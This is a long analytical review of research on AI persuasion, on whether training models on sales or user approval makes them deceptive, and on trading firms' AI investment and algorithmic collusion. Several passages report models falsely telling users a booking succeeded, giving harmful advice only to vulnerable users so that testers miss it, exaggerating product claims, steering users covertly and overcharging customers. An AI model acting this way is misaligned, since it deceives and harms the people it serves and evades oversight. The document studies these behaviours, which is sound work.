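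Experiments with newer models have produced different results. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. A conversation with a model raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the video lasted at most a minute and viewers could not answer back. Chen and colleagues also reused Hackenburg's instruction to rely on facts, which made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13.

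Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with people who had a record of persuading others. Their 56 debaters included four world champions, who had weeks to prepare and cash prizes to win. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then spent eight hours studying their old conversations and what the AI would have said in their place, but they remained 4.1 points behind. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, about 50 words every 90 seconds. Without these limits, it wrote nearly 300 words at once and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12.

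The same team tested whether AI could raise money. People who talked to Claude gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had chatted about something else. Professional fundraisers raised gifts by 7 pence. Some months later, neither group gave detectably more when asked again, and the models' effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Changing opinions and changing behaviour may also require different methods. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations could make people more likely to sign real petitions, by more than 10 percentage points, but that the effects on opinions and on signing were uncorrelated. People who learned more changed their opinions more but were no more likely to sign. Advertisers want people to act, so the results on political opinion may not predict sales.

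### Persuasion outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 Americans use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some of the assistants argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, another group had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

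Because openings were rare, the assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject. Even among users who did, the estimated effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users of the persuasive assistant also found it more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

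Shopping gives a chatbot better opportunities to persuade than politics does, because someone who asks which phone to buy has already raised the subject and wants a recommendation. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ads are most likely to appear with requests like this. The Princeton result may therefore apply to ordinary use better than the political results do, although the Princeton participants were also paid to shop.

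Warnings can also help. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that short warnings about AI persuasion cut its effect by about 48% in two experiments with 3,208 people. In the Princeton study, the warning and labels removed only about a sixth of the effect of instructing the chatbot to persuade. Perhaps people need to know how a chatbot persuades, not just that someone paid for a recommendation, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

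### Three possible sources

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) lists three reasons why a model might produce persuasive text: it learned from examples in its training data, developers rewarded it for persuading, or it is following an instruction. The later experiments roughly indicate how much each contributes.

Some of the ability seems to come from general language skill. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their open models on the same 100,000 ordinary example conversations, with no extra training in persuasion. The largest model had used about 5,000 times as much computing power as the smallest. Persuasiveness rose by 1.8 points with each tenfold increase in computing power, which accounts for a difference of nearly 7 points between the two. The small Llama model achieved 6 points, about half as many as the best GPT-4o. These comparisons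 are approximate, and the open models may have picked up some habits from ChatGPT's post-training, because ChatGPT wrote the example conversations.

The contest with the debaters also suggests that the persuasive ability comes from general skill. The AI won by recalling many relevant facts and writing them down quickly. Programmers and students pay for the same abilities, so developers would have had reason to improve them even without customers in advertising.

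**Training on human approval.** The two versions of GPT-4o show that post-training can greatly affect how persuasive a model is, but OpenAI has not published what it changed between them. The cause may have been training on human approval, or OpenAI may have trained the model to give fuller answers for some other reason. Raters might reward detail, which would make a model more persuasive without anyone intending it.

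Approval can also work against open persuasion. Velez and colleagues generated openly persuasive replies to the opening messages of their users' conversations, then scored the replies with a program that predicts which answers people prefer. The openly persuasive replies scored 0.41 standard deviations lower than the subtle ones. If other measures of approval show the same pattern, training on approval would discourage open persuasion but might not discourage subtle steering.

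Training aimed directly at persuasion has given inconsistent results. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people read arguments from differently trained versions of a small Llama model. Training it to imitate persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations, but further training on pairs of better and worse arguments added nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues instead found little gain from imitation and more from a reward model. The results may differ because Hackenburg and colleagues used the reward model to choose among finished replies in a conversation, while Dalmiere and colleagues changed the model itself and tested single texts.

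**An instruction to persuade.** The Princeton experiment best isolates the effect of telling a model to persuade. Of the 39-point gap between the search page and the persuasive chatbot, the chat format accounted for about 4 points and the instruction for about 34. Without the instruction, the models described sponsored and unsponsored books in almost the same way.

Chat models use persuasive techniques unprompted. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models and found at least one such technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. However, the most common technique was an appeal to logic, and the definition is so broad that almost any reasoned advice counts as persuasion. The researchers did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

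The three contributions cannot be added together, because an instruction works only if the model has the skill to carry it out. General training supplies most of the capability, and the instruction changes how the model uses it.

### What did commercial demand add?

In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the most persuasive models were the Claude models from Anthropic, which sells no advertising. Google's models ranked in the middle, and Grok, whose developer owns the advertising-funded network X, ranked last. This is the opposite of the ranking we would expect if demand from advertisers had created models' ability to persuade, though four developers are too few to prove much. Advertising profits did help pay for the transformer, but advertisers had not asked for it.

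Demand more directly influences how companies use the models. Writing an instruction takes minutes and needs no research, so a seller can have a persuasive chatbot as soon as a capable general model is available. This weakens the effort claim, because a buyer who can get most of an ability by writing an instruction has less reason to fund research into it.

Advertisers' money could still add capability by funding specialised training. The 2021 LessWrong post imagined spending $100 million on 30 million chats to train a persuasive model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations, which would cost about $190,000 at the same price per chat. The reward model helped the open models considerably but added only 0.6 points to the commercial ones, perhaps because their replies were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference. The researchers think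 a less restricted version of their method could do better. A company with millions of recorded sales conversations would also have far more data, and could train the chat model directly instead of only choosing among its replies.

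## Does training a model to win customers make it deceptive?

A company that trained a chat model on its own sales conversations would reward whatever made people buy, including lies. Experiments show that such training can produce a deceptive model, especially when deceit earns more reward than honesty. But in the best-known experiment on selling, misrepresentation rose by only a few pitches per thousand, which could be due to chance.

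### How "Moloch's Bargain" trained its sellers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 (8 billion parameters each), to compete for simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories, and were instructed to stay true to the source. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters.

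In the sales task, the model wrote competing pitches for each of 1,024 products. The 20 buyers commented on two pitches at a time and each chose one. The simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, discarded the losing pitch and taught the model to imitate the winner by minimising

L₁ = −average of ln P(winning pitch | product),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the pitch. The other method, text feedback, also taught the model to predict what the buyers said:

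L₂ = L₁ − average of Σ ln P(comment | product, both pitches),

with the sum taken over all 20 buyers.

Neither formula contains a term for truth. The buyers saw the pitches but not the product description, so they could not punish a false claim. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the description did not mention silicone.

### How much did deception increase?

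After training, the models wrote texts about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. The table gives the share of these texts that GPT-4o flagged.

| What the judge looked for | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Invented figures in campaign statements | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
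| | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Invented figures in social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |

The paper's abstract gives relative changes, which sound much larger than the absolute ones. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches to 27. Qwen's 57% rise is from about 9 pitches to 15. Counts this small can easily differ by five or more by chance, so neither change is clear evidence that training made the model less honest.

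The judge also gave inconsistent results across El and Zou's three runs. In two, it flagged 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before training and after text feedback. The whole 14% increase comes from the other run, in which it flagged 1.76% before and 2.73% after.

The abstract pairs the 14% rise in misrepresentation with a 6.3% increase in sales, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales increase, rejection fine-tuning, raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in populism and invented figures.

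The social media results are larger but contradictory. Qwen's posts with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49, which is very unlikely to be chance. Llama's fell from about 80 to 57, even though its posts also became more popular. The judge counted a text as disinformation if it contained figures missing from the source, so rounding a death toll of 78 up to 80 counted, but a false story without numbers did not.

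For each sales pitch, the judge had to decide whether it recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive business conduct. This is not quite the same as deciding whether the pitch was false. Human checkers agreed with the judge on 18 of 20 pitches.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales again rose, by 18% on average, and populism rose by 19%. But the rate of invented figures in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%.

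### Did deception win the customers?

The "bargain" in the title is competitive success in exchange for honesty, but the sales results do not fit that description well. With the first audience, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% or 40%, depending on the method, yet its pitches beat the untrained model's barely half the time. With the second audience, its pitches won 54% or 58% of the time, but misrepresentation rose by only 6–9%.

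Llama's pitches won 55.9% of contests after text feedback, a gain of 5.9 percentage points. The judge flagged false claims in an additional 0.32% of pitches. Even if each of those pitches had turned an even contest into a certain win, they would have added only 0.16 points. Unless the judge missed many false claims, nearly all of the improvement came from something else, presumably more appealing writing.

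A test with people supports only part of the argument, that training on simulated buyers can produce text real people prefer. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, and 520 of their 925 choices (56%) favoured the trained Llama's version. But the test cannot show whether people preferred deceptive pitches, because at a rate of 2.6%, a set of 49 would contain about one that the judge considered deceptive. The participants also did not spend their own money or receive a disappointing product.

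The simulated buyers also had to buy one of the two products, whereas real customers can leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Chen gave a language model the start of each conversation and asked it to write the customer's next message. Among people who never paid, 25% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 14% of the simulated ones. The real customers tended to say "not now" and stop, while the simulated ones asked about the price. Telling the model that it could lose interest mostly made it wrong about the people who did buy.

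A company that trains a sales agent on simulated customers may therefore reward pressure that would drive real ones away. Chen's evidence concerns pushiness rather than lying, but a model can't learn that either can drive customers away if its simulated buyers never leave. This objection is weaker if AI agents start shopping for people, because then, as El and Zou point out, the simulated buyer is much like the real one.

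### Training on approval

The effects are much stronger when training rewards deceit. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book travel with a tool that failed without the user seeing. Admitting the error usually earned a thumbs-down, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the model learned to give it. The model almost never did these things before training, but started to within a few rounds.

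When only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to give it to them and behave well with everyone else. As a simplified example, suppose that 98 of 100 users reward good advice with +1 and punish harmful advice with −1, and the other two do the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns 96 points, while giving those two harmful advice and the rest good advice earns 100. Training therefore rewards the model for learning any clue to who the two are, such as a remark that suggests dependence on the chatbot.

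Selective harm is hard to detect because a typical tester does not resemble the vulnerable users. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely changed. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by adding examples of safe behaviour, but this had little effect even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about its success, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

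These users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harm. The closest evidence from a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, days after releasing it, because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the part of the reward that limited flattery. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings. The ratings also measured approval rather than purchases.

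Users' complaints did get the update withdrawn, so a developer's reputation can limit what it releases. But this flattery was obvious to many people at once, and harmful advice given to only 2% of users would probably attract far fewer complaints.

### Deception without sales training

A model can deceive customers without any training on sales. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a market in which AI agents sold real data-collection tools to other AI agents. The researchers had run each tool to find out what it could do. Each seller wrote a short description of its tool, and its instructions gave it only the goal of being chosen more often, without mentioning honesty.

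Sellers running on each of five leading models exaggerated. In a market for Amazon data, the human vendors' original descriptions each claimed an average of 0.4 types of data that the tool usually failed to return. After 19 rounds of rewriting, the average was between 0.9 and 1.6 for four of the models, and buyers in those markets still mostly found what they needed. For Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, it was 5.6. The Gemini sellers copied each other's claims until their descriptions were nearly identical, and buyers mostly chose the first tool listed. The buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the rate expected from random choice.

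All five models had the same incentive, so the difference must come from the models themselves or from the software their developers wrap around them. A developer's earlier choices may matter more to a model's honesty than the pressure to sell. Instructions matter too, since Gemini's sellers exaggerated only mildly after Tang and colleagues added a sentence telling them to claim only what their tools returned.

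Telling a model to be honest does not always work. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), four older models wrote product listings after being told to be honest but also to beat their rivals. Between 63% and 80% of the features they added were false. The two experiments' results may differ partly because of the models' age and partly because of how hard the instructions pushed them to win. In both experiments, instructions changed honesty far more than El and Zou's training did.

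### Repeat custom, reputation and liability

People who lie to customers risk losing their trust and their business. Jones and Bergen note that language models do not face the social and reputational consequences that usually discourage people from deceiving others. A company that uses a model still faces some of these consequences, and can take them into account when it chooses what to reward the model for.

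Suppose a lie raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 56%, and the seller earns $10 per sale. The lie gains 60 cents per customer. If one deceived buyer in 20 finds out and takes away $30 of future business, the expected loss is 0.56 × 0.05 × $30, or 84 cents, so the lie loses money overall. A training reward that counts only the first sale leaves out this loss. A company could include refunds and repeat purchases in the reward, but it might have to wait months for that data.

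Repeat business restrains sellers only if cheated customers go elsewhere. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play both sides of a market that resembles car repair, where the customer cannot tell whether a problem is big or small. Sellers that were not told to care about the customer nearly always planned to do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one. Letting customers recognise sellers over 16 rounds reduced this by a few percentage points at most, because customers looked mainly at prices. When sellers were told to maximise their own earnings, customers earned $55 if they could recognise sellers and $160 if they could not.

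Erlei and Meub also tested a liability rule that required sellers to fix the problem. Customers then took part and got working repairs, but sellers still overcharged them. The software made it impossible to break the rule, so the experiment does not show whether the threat of a lawsuit would deter an AI seller.

A financial penalty that sellers can choose to risk is a better test of deterrence. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared two markets of GPT-4o agents, one with only customer ratings and one where sellers could also back their claims with a deposit. Passing off a poor product as a good one earned $6, while honestly selling a good one earned $4. If a buyer successfully challenged the claim, the seller forfeited an $8 deposit, for a net loss of $2. When a deposit was at stake, cheating therefore paid better than honesty only if fewer than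 one in four buyers challenged the claim.

With ratings alone, buyers received an average of 46 misdescribed products per run, about 13% of sales. With deposits this fell to 14, or 3%, and both buyers and sellers earned more. But when the researchers told sellers that they were in a price war, deposits made little difference (8.0 misdescribed products with deposits and 9.8 without). Ratings also become less effective when a seller has no future sales to protect. In the market without deposits, every seller revealed a plan to exploit the final rounds when the researchers questioned it. Lei and colleagues ran each condition only five times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

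Yang and colleagues tested a penalty that a platform could apply without knowing which claims were true. The penalty lowered a seller's rating, and therefore its sales, when it received more complaints than an honest seller would get by mistake. Honest sellers lost nothing, whereas a simpler penalty reduced their sales by 9%. But the penalty alone barely changed what the AI sellers wrote. They became much more honest only when the software also prompted them, after their rating fell, to reconsider what might have caused the fall. The rate of false features then fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two worst models, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. A general reminder given at the same moments, which did not mention ratings or honesty, had no effect.

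In these three studies, the researchers tested already trained models under new market rules instead of training models under those rules. A seller trained with such penalties might become honest without reminders. It might also learn to avoid complaints rather than to avoid lying, as the booking assistant did when Williams and colleagues filtered its training data.

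## What has competition between traders built?

Traders on a modern stock exchange seldom need to persuade anyone, because most orders are anonymous and consist of little more than a price and a quantity. A firm gains an advantage by reacting sooner than others or by better predicting what they will do. For years, firms competed largely by building extremely fast connections between exchanges. More recently, they have been spending billions of dollars on AI models that predict prices, partly from other people's orders.

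### A race to an out-of-date price

Suppose a dealer is offering to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00 when the price of a related contract jumps in Chicago. Everyone watching can see that the shares are now worth £10.02. The dealer sends a message to cancel the offer, and at the same moment five trading firms send messages to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If all six are equally fast, the dealer has a one in six chance of cancelling in time and otherwise loses £20. Profiting from a price that is out of date for a fraction of a second is called latency arbitrage.

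The dealer's expected loss is £16.67. If this happens once for every 33 ordinary trades of the same size, the dealer must charge each ordinary customer about 50p more to cover it. Doubling everyone's speed would leave each firm's chances unchanged, as in the contest where both firms buy the same tool. But a firm that falls behind wins almost nothing, so firms have paid for microwave links between cities, undersea cables, algorithms built into chips, and rooftop space beside exchanges.

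Researchers long struggled to measure these races because the usual market records leave out attempts that came too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used a fuller record that Britain's financial regulator had requested from the London Stock Exchange. The record contained 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 days in 2015, including the exchange's replies to traders whose attempts failed. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went after the same offer at almost the same time and some succeeded while others failed.

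Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 20% of trading volume, or 44% in the FTSE 100 under the broadest definition of a race. The average race was worth only about £2. Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the taking in races but had posted only 42% of the offers taken, so much of the activity consisted of these six taking everyone else's offers.

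Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at roughly 0.005% of the value traded, or 50p on the £10,000 trade in the example. They estimated the total prize at £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion a year in the world's share markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for the worldwide figure. They extrapolated that figure from nine weeks on one exchange, and it leaves out bonds, currencies and futures, where firms run similar races.

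Latency arbitrage is the simplest form of exploitation. The opportunity is so obvious that several firms see it at once and race to take it, so winning depends on speed rather than intelligence. Only about a fifth of these races showed a loss one second later. The faster cables that help firms win don't improve language models. Robert Mercer of Renaissance Technologies said that the fund was right 50.75% of the time. An edge that small can earn billions over enough trades, but improving the predictions requires a better model of the market.

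### Studying companies, then studying each other

A trader can try to predict what a company will earn or what other investors are about to do. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2019), in *Long Run Growth of Financial Data Technology*, modelled how investors choose between the two as computers improve. They call information about companies fundamental data. Demand data is information about other investors' trades, particularly trades unrelated to the asset's value.

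Demand data, such as who is selling a share, is valuable only when some of the other traders are well informed about the company. Suppose a share falls from $50 to $48. Either someone has learned bad news about the company, or a pension fund is selling because it needs cash. If it is the pension fund, the price will probably recover, and a trader who knows this can buy at $48 and make $2. But if no investor has studied the company, the fall can't reflect bad news, so there is no reason to pay for data on who is selling.

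In the model, each investor has a limited capacity for processing data, K, which grows every year. The investor chooses f, the precision of their fundamental data, and x, the precision of their demand data, to maximise

f + q²x, where f² + χx² can be at most K.

The best choice is x/f = q²/χ, where q measures how strongly the price responds to news about the company compared with irrelevant trades, and χ measures how hard demand data is to process compared with company data. If the two are equally hard to process (χ = 1), the share of capacity that goes to demand data is q⁴/(1 + q⁴), which is 6% when q is 0.5 and 94% when q is 2.

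Investors then go through three phases:

1. With poor technology, prices contain little information, q is close to zero, and investors study companies.
2. As technology improves, q rises and investors turn to demand data. This shift feeds itself for a while. Traders who can recognise irrelevant trades can work out what others know from the price, and when they act on it, the price becomes more informative still. Research on companies can fall even though total capacity is growing.
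3. With advanced technology, both kinds of data grow in proportion. A share's value to its owner includes tomorrow's price, which depends on what tomorrow's investors will have learned. Better technology makes that price react more strongly to news that nobody can know today. The added risk stops q from rising indefinitely, so the ratio of the two kinds of data settles down.

In the model, prices become more informative throughout, despite a common fear that they will become less accurate if traders study each other instead of companies. When the pension fund sells, traders with demand data buy, which pushes the price back towards $50. The growing risk from future news reduces the benefit to people who need to sell. In the version Farboodi and Veldkamp fitted to data on large American companies, an uninformed sale of 1% of a company's shares moved the price by 0.6–0.7%, and this effect hardly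 shrank as technology advanced.

Traders' effort may not be well spent even if it makes prices more informative. Farboodi and Veldkamp's basic model fixes companies' earnings in advance, so data only helps some investors gain at others' expense, and society would do best without it. They also sketch versions in which better prices help companies reward managers or raise money, but they did not estimate how large those benefits are.

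Their evidence for the shift is thin, and they call it suggestive. Since 2000, hedge funds that describe themselves as fundamental have lost ground to other strategies. Google searches for "order flow" roughly tripled between 2004 and 2016, while searches for "fundamental analysis" fell by half. But a quantitative fund may also analyze company accounts, and professional traders make up little of Google's traffic. The evidence on prices is stronger. Another team found that share prices became 60% more informative about earnings three years ahead between 1960 and 2010. That fits the model, although better accounting rules might also explain it.

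The timing claim depends more on the order of the phases than on the long-run balance. Opponent modelling comes second because it is profitable only after someone has done the ordinary research. In the Glode–Ordoñez model, firms also turn to rent seeking as technology matures. Both models suggest that an early buyer in a zero-sum market may have good reasons to pay for ordinary knowledge first.

### When learning traders stop competing

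Traders who predict each other well might also learn not to compete too hard. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated informed traders that learn by reinforcement learning. The traders could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to earn more than they would have by competing. Simulated sellers of ordinary goods have done the same.

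Informed traders gain by limiting their orders because those orders move the price. In a simplified example, two traders know that a stock selling for $100 is worth $110, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy.

| Shares bought | Final price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 each | $105.00 | $12,500 each |
| 3,333 each | $106.67 | $11,111 each |
| 3,750 and 2,500 | $106.25 | $14,063 and $9,375 |

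The second row is the competitive outcome, where neither trader can gain by changing their order alone. Both do better if they both hold back, as in the first row, but then each is tempted to buy more, as in the third. Holding back also leaves the price further from the true value of $110, so other investors learn less from it.

The programs sustained restraint in two ways. One was a price-trigger strategy, which they learned when there was little random trading and prices were slow to reflect the asset's value. Each program held back as long as the price stayed near the level that joint restraint would produce, and traded aggressively after a large deviation. The threat of losing future profits made cheating unattractive. In the example, a price of $106.25 would suggest that the other trader had cheated. If strangers often bought an extra 1,250 shares by chance, the price would no longer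 be a reliable sign of cheating. Dou and colleagues proved that even perfectly rational traders cannot collude this way when random trading is heavy or prices are efficient.

The programs still earned excess profits in those markets because of a flaw in how they learned. Dou and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a score for each action and usually picks the one with the highest score. Suppose cautious trading always earns 10, while aggressive trading earns 31 or loses 9 with equal probability, for an average of 11. After each trade, the program's new score is 90% of the old score plus 10% of the latest result. If the score for aggressive trading starts at 11, a single loss lowers it to 9, and the program switches to caution. Unless the program later experiments, that score stays at 9, below the true average. A run of wins also distorts the score, but the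 program keeps trading aggressively, so the score drifts back towards the average. If the latest result counted for only 1%, the program would switch only after six losses in a row.

The programs all learned to be too cautious in the same way, so they profited at the expense of people who traded for unrelated reasons. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Only the first involves anything like an adversarial capability. The second harms other investors because the programs are bad at learning, and a regulator would find no plan to collude.

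Neither result shows that real traders collude. The programs remembered only the previous period's price and asset value, and all used identical settings. Dou and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. They argue that firms would avoid upgrading to better algorithms because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. By the same reasoning, firms would not have paid for microwave links, but they did. A firm that upgrades first can profit until the others catch up, and one that doesn't upgrade loses to those that do. Trading firms' recent spending suggests that they are trying hard to outdo each other.

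### What trading firms are buying now

CoreWeave (2026), which rents out computing power for AI, announced in April 2026 that the trading firm Jane Street had committed about $6 billion to use its systems and bought $1 billion of its shares. In September, Reuters' *Crusoe signs $13 billion AI cloud deal with Jane Street* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report of a second contract, with Crusoe, worth around $13 billion over five years. That contract averages $2.6 billion a year, about half the estimated annual worldwide prize from latency arbitrage in shares.

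Jane Street earned a record $39.6 billion from trading in 2025, according to 杨 in *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺* ("Report: Jane Street plans to build its own data centres to cope with a shortage of computing power"). The firm wants another 100 to 200 megawatts of data-centre capacity, partly to train models that predict asset prices.

Other firms are also buying. The table combines these reports with claims from firms' websites and job advertisements that McMurray collected in October 2026 for *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*.

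| Firm | Graphics chips | Other spending |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | Tens of thousands, with plans for hundreds of thousands | Two cloud contracts worth about $19 billion |
| XTX Markets | Over 25,000 | Over $1 billion on a data centre in Finland |
| Hudson River Trading | A fleet "larger than most national labs" | A data centre inside a Norwegian mountain, and four cloud suppliers |
| Susquehanna | Thousands | None listed |
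| Jump Trading | Thousands, including Google's own AI chips | None listed |

Firms have a reason to exaggerate when recruiting, and the chips differ in power. Even so, XTX's total is two and a half times the number of chips in the computer High-Flyer built before it founded DeepSeek. This partly supports the effort claim, since trading pays for AI development on a large scale, but it does not show that trading pays for a larger share than other uses do.

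Hudson River Trading, which handles roughly 10% of American share trading, has said the most about what it builds. In *Foundation Models for Automated Trading*, a 2025 machine-learning conference talk, Marc Khoury described training on market data equivalent to trillions of tokens, about as much as developers use for the largest language models. Chicago Booth's *Can AI Map Wall Street's Genome?* reports that the data covers more than two decades of share, futures and cryptocurrency trading. The firm's model treats the market as a sequence of orders, cancellations and trades, much as a language model treats text as a sequence of words. Khoury said its predictions improved as the firm added data.

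This is opponent modelling on a very large scale, and the opponents respond. Hudson River Trading's *Machine Learning at HRT* tells applicants that the models must cope with "adversarial actors who adapt to our behavior and train against our latest models". A pattern that predicts rivals' orders today may disappear once they notice someone profiting from it, so the firm must keep paying for research just to maintain its position.

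Academic work gives a better idea of how well such models predict. Researchers at Tampere University in Finland trained a small transformer on 470 million Nasdaq messages about four companies' shares. According to Chicago Booth, the model predicted the type of the next message, out of 293 possibilities, nearly 28% of the time, compared with about 6% for earlier models and 0.3% for guessing. Juho Kanniainen, one of the researchers, attributes the patterns the model found to trading algorithms that react to each other in long chains. Another group hid one holding in an investor's portfolio and trained a model to identify it from the others. At its best, the model had over 60% predictive power, compared with about 15% for simpler recommender systems.

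Like the click models in advertising, these models have only a narrow version of the skill. A model can learn that a burst of cancellations usually comes before a fall in price without modelling who cancelled or why.

Larger models do not always perform better, either. In a study of share returns in 94 countries, an older method that combines many simple decision trees returned about 47% a year, compared with 37% for the best transformer trained on financial data. Firms also use some of their computing power to study the economy itself rather than each other's orders. McMurray notes that Jane Street and others use language models to interpret sources such as satellite images, which can contain information about the economy. This mix of the two resembles Farboodi and Veldkamp's third phase, though firms do not publish how they divide their effort.

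### Does the knowledge leave the building?

A trading method loses value once rivals have it, so firms keep their best work secret. Hudson River Trading has disclosed more than its competitors, but it publicly described only its problem, not its solution, and later declined to comment to Chicago Booth on its AI training.

Secrecy weakens the carry-over claim, and so does how specialised the models are. Chicago Booth reports that a model trained on order messages a few thousandths of a second apart cannot predict daily returns or bond portfolios. General forecasting models, trained on data such as weather and electricity use, also did poorly on shares until researchers trained the same designs from scratch on financial data. If knowledge of one market transfers so badly to another, it is unlikely to help much with a chatbot. As in advertising, the transfer so far has mostly gone the other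 way, from general AI to finance. For example, the Finnish team and the portfolio researchers both adapted Google's BERT.

People who change jobs could still take general methods with them. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from October 2026, says that several employees left Hudson River Trading for OpenAI and that researchers from Two Sigma, a hedge fund, joined Anthropic. Former Google DeepMind scientists have moved to Jump Trading and Citadel Securities. Someone who has spent years training large models on noisy data could use that experience at an AI laboratory without revealing any trades.

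Trading firms also pay for research that they do not fully control. Hedgeweek reports that Qube Research & Technologies sponsors more than 70 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, and that G-Research supports 43 doctoral students at eight British universities. Capital Fund Management in Paris has set up a laboratory for long-term academic research that does not have to produce trading signals immediately. The firms hope to recruit the researchers or spot useful advances early. First-year pay for new machine-learning PhDs has reached $450,000 to $650,000, which draws some of them away from other research. Trading money may therefore affect general AI more by changing where researchers work than through any particular skill that traders ask for.

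### What do ordinary investors get?

The shift from trading floors to computers has made trading cheaper. Aquilina and colleagues, who criticize the speed race, accept that the shift brought "clear, measurable improvements" overall. But most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, so it is not evidence that today's spending on speed or AI lowers costs further.

In the London data, an investor buying £10,000 of shares paid about £3 for the dealer's services, of which latency arbitrage accounted for roughly 50p. That is too little to matter to a household planning for retirement. At the same rate, a pension fund that trades £10 billion a year would lose about £500,000, and its members would bear that cost without seeing it.

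Better prediction could benefit these investors. A dealer who can tell when the price is about to move faces less risk and can offer a better price, and competition should push dealers to pass on some of the saving. Jane Street told CoreWeave that its models help make markets more efficient. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, however, more data makes prices more informative without making trading much cheaper. But they measure how far an uninformed order moves the price, not the dealer's fee on a small order, so costs could fall for a household while staying the same for a large fund.

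### Would different rules change what firms build?

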